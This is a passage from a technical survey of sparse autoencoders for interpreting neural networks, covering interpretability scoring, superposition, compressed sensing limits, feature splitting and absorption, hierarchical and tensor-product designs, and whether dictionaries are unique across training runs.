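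The scores also depend on choices made in the scoring procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and their wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. Fuzzing was the least reliable score overall. Rewording a description without changing its meaning could change which features scored well. As a result, stable differences between features explained only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores, compared with 82% and 93% for detection on the two models tested. This weakens confidence in Heap and colleagues' main measure. However, average scores were more stable than those of individual features, and Heap and colleagues also found similar detection scores for trained and random models.

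Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some fuzzing tests can be passed without a description. Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, stored passages centred on the token where the feature was strongest. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" had an accuracy of 0.979 on 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions. The site had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Chen found no sign that the language models used this shortcut, but very few items could have revealed it. The shortcut probably doesn't explain Heap and colleagues' result, because a shortcut in the test's layout should also have raised their control's scores.

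An SAE can get high scores on a trained network even when it has learned very little. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each atom's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. In a test similar to detection, the descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restriction is looser than it sounds, because an atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction, while two random directions in that layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the atoms were fixed, one type of SAE accounted for only 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%.

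Other measures separate learned features from random ones more clearly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAE features with labels on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. One of its scores fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, but it did not test an SAE trained on a random network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) did, using GPT-2. Features from the random network again had high detection scores, but they did not recur when the SAE started from different random weights. Features from trained networks recur more often, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of features in one large SAE on Llama 3 8B were shared between runs.

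## Why use more directions than the network has dimensions?

Five numbers describe any of the white shapes, but the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million working atoms. A layer with a few thousand dimensions can hold only a few thousand perpendicular directions. A dictionary with millions of atoms therefore makes sense only if the network stores features in directions that are not all perpendicular and can still distinguish them. Small networks can do this if only a few features are active at a time.

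### Superposition in a toy network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze $n$ features into $m < n$ dimensions and then recover them:

$$h = Df, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top h + b).$$

Here $f$ holds the true values of the features, column $d_i$ of $D$ is the direction the network gives to feature $i$, and $b$ is a vector of constants. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the others, and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when it is on. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features the designers set as more important.

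The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. If we leave out the constants, the network can drop one feature, give both the same direction with length 0.71 each, or give them opposite directions.

| Arrangement | Expected error | Features on 5% of the time | Features always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | $p/3$ | 0.0167 | 0.33 |
| Same direction | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | 0.0160 | 0.08 |
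| Opposite directions | $p^2/3$ | 0.0008 | 0.33 |

With opposite directions, the network makes no error when only one feature is on, because the reading for the other feature is negative and ReLU turns it into zero. When both are on, they partly cancel, and each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. This error, called interference, happens with probability $p^2$, so it matters little if both features are rare. Of the three arrangements, opposite directions give the lowest error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without constants exactly in a comment published with the paper, and found that the two features get nearly the same direction when they are frequent and both important.

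Without the ReLU, storing an extra feature always adds more error through interference than it removes. The network then keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, much like PCA. The ReLU network does the same when features are always on, but stores more of them as they become rarer. When it had two dimensions for five features that were each on 5% of the time, it arranged their directions as a pentagon. If the directions have length 1, each feature adds a false reading of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings. Adding a negative constant can remove the small positive ones. This also lowers the correct reading, so the network lengthens the directions to compensate.

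Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$\frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2},$$

where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a feature in a pentagon scores 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered around fractions like these. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

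When two features $a$ and $b$ tend to turn on together, the network makes their directions perpendicular if it can, and otherwise places them close together. If it has no room to represent both, it stores their principal component $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and discards the difference between them. Frequent, correlated features therefore push a network towards using a few shared directions, while rare features push it towards superposition.

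Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs one neuron for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons could compute the absolute values of only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons, though with some error.

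Several outside researchers replicated the basic results, which show that superposition can be the best solution for a network whose inputs are sparse features. But the experimenters built those features into the data, and nobody knows in advance whether a language model's activations consist of similar features.

### How many features fit?

Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies how to recover a long vector with few non-zero entries from a short list of weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues use one of its central results. In various settings, a vector with $n$ entries, of which at most $k$ are non-zero, is recoverable from $m$ sums only if $m$ grows at least in proportion to

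$$k \log(n/k).$$

With figures like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, 12 million features with 300 active at a time, the formula gives about 3,200 using natural logarithms. The real requirement is some multiple of this, which depends on the setting. Doubling the total number of features adds only about 200 if the number active at once stays the same, while doubling the number active at once nearly doubles the result.

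Capacity is still limited if each new feature is on as often as the old ones, because $k$ then rises along with $n$. With $k = pn$, the formula becomes $n\,p \log(1/p)$, which is proportional to $n$. If we ignore the unknown multiple, about 22 features fit in each dimension when each feature is on 1% of the time, and about 1,100 fit when each is on once in 10,000 inputs. Networks can therefore store many more features than dimensions mainly when the features are rare.

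Compressed sensing also assumes that one knows the directions and can use any recovery procedure, including slow ones with many steps. The toy network has only one weighted sum and a ReLU, so Elhage and colleagues read the result as an upper limit on superposition. Someone studying a real network has to learn the directions from its activations. The earlier artificial test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions showed that an SAE can fail to learn them while still reconstructing the activations fairly well.

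### Different assumptions, different units

Templeton and colleagues regard dictionary learning as part of the literature on disentanglement, since both involve looking for directions that isolate factors of variation. They point out, however, that disentanglement researchers generally assume there are at most as many features as dimensions, while those who use dictionary learning together with the superposition hypothesis assume there are more.

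One reason to use more directions, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that thousands of rare features may matter a great deal together even if none matters much alone. Disentanglement methods usually look for a small set of important variables, such as an object's orientation. Elhage and colleagues also suggest that superposition may partly explain why disentanglement is hard. A variational autoencoder's prior pushes its codes towards a Gaussian distribution. A sum of many sparse features is closer to Gaussian than a single sparse feature is, so the prior may lead the model to mix them. They had not investigated superposition in such models, so this remains a conjecture.

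A dictionary may also be much larger than a factor model without capturing more variation in the data, because the two traditions count differently. Horizontal position in the white shapes is one factor, but a dictionary whose atoms are either on or off needs 32 atoms for it, one for each position. Treating all five factors this way takes 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113 atoms, with five active for each image. A dictionary with one atom for every possible image would need 737,280 atoms, with one active for each image.

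### Ten shapes and ten colours

Suppose each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours, and that a network represents them with 20 perpendicular directions of length 1. Its activation for shape $i$ in colour $j$ is

$$h = s_i + c_j.$$

Suppose objects come in ten shapes and ten colours. A factor model needs two categorical variables, shape and colour. One dictionary has 20 atoms, one for each shape and each colour, and represents an object with two atoms active at strength 1. Another has 100 unit-length atoms, one for each combination, pointing along $s_i + c_j$, the sum of the shape and colour directions. Since that sum has length $\sqrt2$, this dictionary represents the object with one atom active at strength about 1.41.

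Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. The L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths, is $2\lambda$ for the 20 atoms and $1.41\lambda$ for the 100. The combinations therefore have the lower loss under any such penalty if the dictionary has room for them, and the advantage grows with $\lambda$ (as long as the penalty isn't strong enough to spoil the reconstruction). A Top-K SAE that allows only one active atom must use the combinations. If it allows two, both dictionaries fit equally well, since it doesn't penalize strength.

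This is one way in which feature splitting arises. A small dictionary has an atom for red, while a larger one may have atoms for red squares and red hearts. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as characters. In larger dictionaries it split into features for digits, for letters and for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger dictionaries can also contain new features. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

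Atoms for combinations work badly on combinations missing from the training data. Suppose the data contained no red hearts. The 20 atoms can still reconstruct one exactly from "red" and "heart". Among the atoms for the other 99 combinations, the closest one leaves 75% of the red heart's squared length unexplained. The best mixture of them still leaves 10% unexplained and uses 18 atoms, those for the nine other red shapes and the nine hearts in other colors.

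Neither dictionary can show which features belong to which object if the network simply adds up the objects' vectors. A red heart beside a blue square then gives the same activation as a blue heart beside a red square, so no dictionary can distinguish the two images. The activation itself would have to record which colour goes with which shape. Elhage and colleagues mention this as the binding problem, known from neuroscience, but their toy models don't address it.

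### Dogs and labradors

The penalty can also distort a dictionary without making it larger. Let $d$ be a direction for dogs and $l$ a perpendicular direction for what distinguishes labradors from other dogs, both of length 1. The network represents a typical dog as $d$ and a labrador as $d + l$. With atoms for $d$ and $l$, a labrador activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If we replace $l$ with an atom along $d + l$, a labrador activates only that atom, for a total of 1.41. There are still two atoms and the reconstruction is still exact, but the "dog" atom no longer activates for labradors. Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it feature absorption. In their example, an atom for words starting with S fails to activate on the word "short" because a more specific atom activates instead.

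Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any dictionary must satisfy if no small change can improve it. The analysis gives each input the best possible code, which leaves aside the limits of a one-step encoder. For two atoms at an angle $\theta$, where the second is sometimes off, the condition is

$$\min_{f_1 = 0}\frac{f_2 - \bar f_2}{\bar f_2} \;\leq\; -\cos\theta \;\leq\; \max_{f_1 = 0}\frac{f_2 - \bar f_2}{\bar f_2}.$$

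$\bar f_2$ is the average strength of the second atom over all inputs, while the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs for which the first atom is off. The same condition must hold with the atoms swapped.

Suppose the second atom is on for 2% of inputs, always at strength 1. If it stands for "outdoors" and turns on independently of "dog", its strength is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 while "dog" is off. The two limits are then −1 and 49, so any angle is allowed. If it stands for "labrador", its strength is always 0 while "dog" is off. Both limits are then −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the atoms must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate "dog" and "labrador" atoms if "labrador" turns on only while "dog" is on. It has to use atoms that can be active separately, either by splitting dogs into breeds or by restricting "dog" to dogs that don't have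 their own atom.

Under another of Dorrell's conditions, a dictionary with no atom for labradors must mix some of the labrador direction into its "dog" atom, even when the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. The atom's direction then depends partly on how many of the dogs in the training data were labradors.

Feature splitting is not evidence that a network lacks the broader concept, because the method would split the concept whether or not the network gives it its own direction. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 and found no violations of the theory's conditions among about 14 million pairs of features. This supports applying the theory to real SAEs, but the conditions are necessary rather than sufficient, and meeting them doesn't show that the atoms correspond to concepts.

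### Continuous quantities

A number that varies along a line can also need more than one atom, because an atom's strength can't be negative. Dorrell shows that one atom is enough if the number is at its lowest value for more than half of the inputs. Otherwise, when the penalty is small, the best dictionary uses two atoms pointing in opposite directions. The horizontal position of the white shapes takes 32 values equally often, so if a network stored it along one direction, an SAE would use two atoms for it, one for the left half of the picture and one for the right. In 2025, Sun and colleagues observed pairs like this in Gemma 2, among features active on 10% to 50% of tokens. The pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative strengths.

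Curved quantities need more atoms. Suppose a network stores the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1. A single angle identifies the point. If the dictionary has $M$ evenly spaced atoms and only one may be active, the worst point lies halfway between two neighbours, and its squared error is

$$\sin^2(\pi/M).$$

The error is 0.146 with 8 atoms and 0.010 with 32. Reducing it tenfold takes about three times as many atoms. On the surface of a sphere, where two numbers specify a point, the same reduction takes about ten times as many.

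If the code may use two atoms at once, four atoms (up, down, left and right) are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. But the L1 penalty is lower with more atoms. A point with its own atom has a penalty of exactly $\lambda$, while a point on the diagonal has a penalty of $1.41\lambda$ with four atoms. The largest penalty for any point falls to $1.08\lambda$ with 8 atoms and $1.005\lambda$ with 32, so every increase in $M$ lowers the loss a little further. The atoms therefore end up tiling the circle, with one responding to early March, the next to mid-March, and so on. Someone reading their descriptions one at a time might never notice that the atoms form a circle.

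According to Dorrell's theory, the best very wide dictionary uses one atom for each distinct ray from the SAE's constant vector through an activation. The exceptions are activations so close to the constant vector that the penalty outweighs the benefit of encoding them. In a test with data shaped like a cross, only four of the 30 available atoms became active, one for each arm. The shapes and colours lie on 100 rays, so they get 100 atoms. Data on a circle lie on infinitely many rays, so no finite dictionary is the best possible one.

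### Designs for other geometries

An ordinary SAE is therefore built on the assumption that concepts are rays that start from a common point, add up, and can turn on and off separately. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hindupur and colleagues showing that every SAE design implies such geometric assumptions, and that several standard designs conflict with plausible geometries. Researchers have responded with designs for particular structures.

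| Design | Structure it allows for |
|---|---|
| SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty | Concepts that add up and can turn off separately |
| Top-K SAE | The same, with a fixed maximum number of concepts per input |
| SAE with positive and negative strengths | Concepts with two opposite ends, such as left and right |
| Matryoshka SAE | Groups of atoms that range from coarse to fine |
| Hierarchical SAE | Broad concepts, each with its own small space of subtypes |

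Muchane and colleagues' hierarchical SAE follows a finding by Park and colleagues from 2024. In the language models that Park and colleagues studied, "corgi" was roughly the vector for "dog" plus a second vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The vectors that distinguish the various breeds lay together in a space of few dimensions. The hierarchical SAE therefore has a top-level Top-K SAE for broad concepts and a small SAE attached to each of its atoms. For each active parent atom it projects the activation into that parent's small space, picks one child and adds the child's vector to the reconstruction:

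$$\hat h = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{active parents}} \big(f_j d_j + U_j\, g_j(P_j h)\big).$$

$P_j$ projects into the small space, $g_j$ is the small SAE with one active atom, and $U_j$ maps the result back to the full space. A child can be active only when its parent is, so if "labrador" is a child of "dog", it can't switch "dog" off. This prevents the kind of absorption described above within such pairs. The small SAEs add very little computation because only those of the active parents run.

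Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on 1 billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary Top-K SAE, and they report that it was at least as easy to interpret. One parent atom responded to marriage, including the Serbian and Hindi words for a wedding, and had separate children for divorce, engagement and marriage. Better reconstruction doesn't prove that the network uses a hierarchy, because a model with $k$ active parents can also use up to $k$ children, which gives it more ways to fit the same activation. The examples show that the design can find sensible groupings without labels.

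The evidence on curved features is less direct. Templeton and colleagues consider it plausible that networks store curved or higher-dimensional features in superposition, but did not test this. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) and Stevinson and colleagues (2026) on circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months of the year. For such features, a group of atoms that together span a plane is a more natural unit than a single atom. None of the designs in the table has a circular coordinate, so someone still has to recognise which atoms belong together.

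### Composition

Adding up concepts can lose information, as the example of the red heart and blue square shows. It also loses the order of a sequence, because the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum as those for 7, 1 and 2. Separate atoms for "2 in first place" and "2 in third place" preserve the order, but the dictionary then doesn't show that both atoms involve the number 2.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose an older scheme called a tensor product representation. Each item has a vector $a$, called a filler, and each position has a vector $r$, called a role. The representation adds up their products,

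$$\sum_i a_i r_i^\top,$$

where $a_i r_i^\top$ is a table that multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the filler in any chosen role. Applied to the image, with colours as fillers and shapes as roles, "red in the heart plus blue in the square" gives a different table from "blue in the heart plus red in the square".

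They tested the scheme on networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They learned the filler and role vectors and a linear map from the table to the network's activation, then gave the decoder the resulting approximation instead of the real activation. The decoder still produced the right output 99.97% of the time on average. For English sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the approximation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in three embedding models and more than 60% in three language models.

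The sentences used 77 occupations and 5 verbs. A dictionary with one atom per sentence would need up to 29,645 atoms, and one with an atom per word and position would need 159. The tensor product needs 82 word vectors and 3 role vectors, plus the linear map. However, Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles and used sentences with a fixed structure. Ordinary text has no obvious list of roles, and its structure varies from sentence to sentence. Each product of a filler and a role is also a direction, so their results are compatible with a large dictionary and add a rule that relates the directions to one another.

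### Choosing between few factors and many atoms

Whether a large dictionary covers a concept depends mainly on how often the concept appears. Templeton and colleagues searched three dictionaries for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working atoms. To have the same chance, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working atoms.

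Even Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them. Combinations of other features may still represent the missing boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. They estimate that extracting every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

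Dictionaries also depend on the data they were trained on. Dorrell applied the GPT-2 dictionary, trained on English web text, to other material. No pairs of features violated the conditions on English Wikipedia, but some did on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code. One feature that responded to French loan words in English text was active very widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a feature for words like "as" was active. This made the first feature a parent of the second, which an optimal dictionary for French would not allow. The test needs no labels, so it could be an easy way to detect that a dictionary no longer fits the data.

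| | Few factors | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limited to a few variables that affect much of the data | Broad, but incomplete even with millions of atoms |
| Rare concepts | Left out or merged into other coordinates | Get an atom if the dictionary is large enough |
| Compactness | 5 numbers for the white shapes | 113 atoms, or up to 737,280 |
| Continuous variation | One or two coordinates | Opposite pairs or tilings |
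| Composition | A new combination is a new setting of the same coordinates | Works for separate atoms, but not for atoms that stand for combinations |
| Reading cost | People can inspect every coordinate | People need automatic descriptions and still have to find related atoms |
| Out-of-sample use | Works if the same factors apply and the encoder copes with the new data | Features can overlap in new ways or lack a needed atom |

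The left column describes a factor model that has found the right factors, which the earlier results show is not guaranteed. If such a model can be learned, it is the better description of the white shapes or the light tunnel, where a few quantities determine everything. For a language model that has to recognise millions of people and places, a handful of continuous coordinates would leave out most of what the model has learned. A factor model could include a separate yes-or-no variable for each person or place, but almost all of these variables would be zero for any given text, so the factor model would look much like a sparse dictionary.

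### Challenges to the sparse account

The sparse account assumes that a network represents concepts linearly, and testing this assumption depends on choosing the right concepts. Neel Nanda gives an example in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, but linear probes could not detect whether a square held a black or a white piece. Nanda found that they could detect whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which turned an apparent counterexample to linear representation into evidence for it. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher tested for the wrong concept.

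Costa and Tolooshams challenge the common practice of measuring interference by the angle between directions. Two features interfere only if they are active together, so their measure is

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. The atoms for red hearts and red squares have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but if every image contains a single object, their interference is zero. Training an SAE to make all its atoms as perpendicular as possible would therefore penalise overlap that does no harm and that records something true, namely that both are red.

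A more direct challenge is whether researchers need a learned dictionary at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves the model's preference for the correct form when every other part is fixed at its average value. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP blocks, which mix the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons inside the blocks instead required about a hundredth as many parts. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons preserved the preference almost completely, so the circuits made of neurons were about as sparse as those made of SAE features.

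Arora and colleagues also studied prompts that ask for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. Using neurons avoids both training an SAE and its reconstruction error. But a small set of neurons can control one behaviour even if each of them also responds to unrelated things in other contexts. MLP blocks also usually contain several times as many neurons as the layer they write to has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions already form an overcomplete set, learned during the network's own training.

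## Does the same network always yield the same dictionary?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer, with the same data and settings, might learn the same atoms but use different ones to describe a particular input, or they might learn different atoms. So we need to know whether each activation has only one sparse code in a given dictionary, and whether only one dictionary fits the activations. Mathematicians had found conditions for both kinds of uniqueness, on idealised data, well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

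### When is a sparse code unique?

Take a fixed dictionary $D$ and codes with at most $k$ non-zero weights. No activation has more than one such code if every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The proof is short. If $f$ and $f'$ give the same activation, then

$$Df = Df' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(f - f') = 0.$$

The codes $f$ and $f'$ each have at most $k$ non-zero weights, so $f - f'$ has at most $2k$. The atoms weighted by $f - f'$ sum to zero, and if these atoms are linearly independent, every weight must be zero, so $f = f'$.

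The dictionary with one atom for each combination of shape and colour fails this condition for $k = 2$. The atoms for a red heart and a blue square have the same sum as those for a blue heart and a red square, so the four atoms are linearly dependent and two different codes give the same activation. Every failure of the condition gives some activation two codes if weights can be negative, but codes may still be unique if weights can't be negative, as in most SAEs. This happens with the three directions at 120 degrees, because every point in the plane lies either along one of them or between exactly two.

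A layer with $p$ dimensions can have at most $p$ independent atoms, so the condition requires $2k \leq p$. That is easy to meet with 768 dimensions and 40 active atoms, and atoms pointing in random directions would almost certainly be independent. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, suggest checking the condition after training, but a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about $10^{170}$ sets of 80, too many to check one by one. They point to tests that need less computation, based on the overlap between pairs of atoms. If $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two atoms, ignoring sign, any set of fewer than $1 + 1/\mu$ atoms is independent. For sets of 80, $\mu$ would have to be below 0.013. But among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have a similarity of about 0.033 or more, so this test can't confirm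 the condition for any dictionary of that size.

Independence is also not enough when the reconstruction is only approximate, because atoms that are nearly dependent can give almost the same activation from very different codes. Compressed sensing uses a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \leq \|Dv\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|v\|^2$$

for every $v$ with at most $2k$ non-zero weights. If two codes both reconstruct an activation with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then $\|D(f-f')\|$ is at most $2\varepsilon$, so the codes differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Suppose the activation has length 1 and both reconstructions miss 16% of its squared length, so that $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Even with $\delta = 0$, the bound allows the codes to differ by 0.8. An SAE that leaves out a substantial part of each activation gets little from this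 guarantee.

### When is the dictionary unique?

Suppose exactly two atoms are active at a time. Activations that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet along the direction of atom 1. We could replace atoms 1 and 2 with any other two directions in their plane without affecting the fit there, but the new atom 1 would no longer fit the data in the plane it shares with atom 3. So the different combinations in which an atom appears determine its direction.

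Squires and Ravikumar prove a general version, adapted from a 2006 theorem by Aharon and colleagues. They assume that activations are exact weighted sums of at most $k$ atoms, that any $2k$ atoms are independent, and that every combination of $k$ atoms occurs, with strengths spread over a continuous range. The distribution of activations then determines the dictionary, up to the order and scale of the atoms. To prove this, they consider a second dictionary of the same size and the linear map that turns one dictionary's codes into the other's. This map must turn every code with at most $k$ active atoms into another such code, so it must send each atom's axis to the axis of a single atom in the second dictionary, by the same argument about intersections as with the planes.

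If two atoms are always active together, the data determine only the plane they span, and many pairs of directions in that plane fit equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together.

These results assume that we know the whole distribution of activations. With finite data, one theorem requires a suitable set of

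$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

codes, where $m$ is the number of atoms. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to Top-K SAEs. For 16 atoms with three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800, and for 4,096 atoms with 40 active it gives more than $10^{190}$. A smaller set may be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise that for any dataset a researcher could collect.

Song and colleagues argue that training pushes Top-K SAEs towards the theorem's conditions. The number of active atoms is exactly $k$, the loss penalises reconstruction error, and a good encoder should recover the code behind an activation. If training fully met these conditions on sufficiently varied data, any two runs would yield the same dictionary. In practice, SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and a one-step encoder can miss the right code even when the dictionary contains the right atoms.

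### Dictionary learning and independent component analysis in one framework

The framework of Squires and Ravikumar helps to explain why these theorems don't conflict with the proof that unlabelled data can't identify independent factors. It treats concept extraction as identifying a generative model, made up of a distribution of concepts and a mixing step that turns concepts into activations. Two models that produce the same distribution of activations fit the data equally well, so we can choose between them only by using the assumptions.

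Redescribing a model's concepts, for example by rotating them, yields a rival model if the new concepts still meet the assumptions about concepts and the correspondingly altered mixing still meets the assumptions about mixing. Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem is that the model is identifiable if the only redescriptions that meet both conditions are harmless, such as changes of order and scale.

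Independent component analysis (ICA) illustrates this. If the mixing is linear, only linear redescriptions pass the test for mixing. If the concepts must also be independent with variance 1, only rotations and reflections remain, because they preserve the distribution of independent Gaussians. If at most one concept can be Gaussian, only changes of order and sign remain.

| Assumptions about concepts | Assumptions about mixing | Redescriptions that remain |
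|---|---|---|
| Independent | Any invertible function | Many that mix the concepts, including bent rotations |
| Independent and Gaussian, with variance 1 | Linear, without loss of information | Rotations and reflections |
| Independent, with variance 1 and at most one Gaussian | Linear, without loss of information | Changes of order and sign |
| At most $k$ active, with every combination of $k$ occurring | Linear, with any $2k$ atoms independent | Changes of order and scale |

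The impossibility theorem belongs to the first row and dictionary learning to the last. A cloud of independent Gaussian values looks the same after a rotation. But if only one of two features is active at a time, the activations form a cross, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns every code with one active feature into a code with two. Dictionary learning requires the concepts to be sparse and to combine linearly, but not to be independent.

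The framework also covers noisy mixing, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose an activation takes two values, $u$ and $v$, equally often. There might be two equally common concepts, one always producing $u$ and the other always producing $v$. Or one concept might occur three quarters of the time and produce $u$ in two thirds of those cases and $v$ in the others, while a second concept occurs the rest of the time and always produces $v$. Both models give $u$ half the time, but observing $v$ identifies the concept only under the first model, since both concepts are equally likely under the second. Squires and Ravikumar avoid this ambiguity by restricting the noise, for instance to Gaussian noise with the same known spread in every model.

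### If concepts aren't linear or sparse

Without linear mixing, sparsity is not enough to determine the dictionary. Suppose two features are sometimes off and otherwise have independent Gaussian strengths. A rival model could leave the codes unchanged when at most one feature is active, but rotate the two strengths by 45 degrees when both are. The rotated codes are just as sparse and have the same distribution. A suitable non-linear decoder would turn them into the same activations, so the rival can be excluded only by assuming linear mixing, not by examining the data.

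Linearity without sparsity fails too, because an overcomplete dictionary can then write the same activation in many ways.

Curved features are a more realistic problem. Suppose a network stores the time of year on a circle, all dates are equally common, and the dictionary covers the circle with evenly spaced atoms. Rotating all the atoms by the same small angle gives another dictionary with the same loss, so there is no unique best one. With eight atoms, matched atoms from two runs would be at most 22.5 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. By this measure the dictionaries would agree closely, even though an atom for early March in one run might be matched with one for late March in the other.

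In a real network, probably no model in the assumed class fits the activations exactly. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what is identifiable in that case, so experiments are needed to find out whether SAEs give reproducible results on real networks.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-K SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the two SAEs' atoms one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, 42% of the atoms were shared. Matching each atom to its nearest neighbour, even if several atoms had the same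 one, made almost no difference.

With nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of SAEs increased, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Many of the unmatched atoms seemed interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest available partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Shared atoms had higher scores on average, but a researcher who trained only one SAE would miss many features that are easy to describe.

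Runs might produce different dictionaries because several are equally good, or because training fails to find a single best one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many local optima where training can settle. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, which fits that explanation. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced it. The lower overlap in larger dictionaries is a problem for the idea that SAEs approach a definitive list of features as they grow.

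Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They measure agreement between two dictionaries with a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) that compares directions:

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ pairs each atom $d_i$ of one dictionary with an atom of the other. Top-K SAEs reached about 0.80 on language-model activations. Matched atoms also tended to have similar descriptions when their dictionaries agreed closely.

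In an artificial test with 16 known atoms in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, Top-K SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary and ordinary SAEs scored 0.63. During training, agreement between runs tracked agreement with the true dictionary, so Song and colleagues propose using it as a substitute when the true dictionary is unknown. But two random dictionaries of this size in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6, so the ordinary SAEs had hardly found the atoms. In 768 dimensions, 0.6 would be far above chance, which makes scores hard to compare between experiments.

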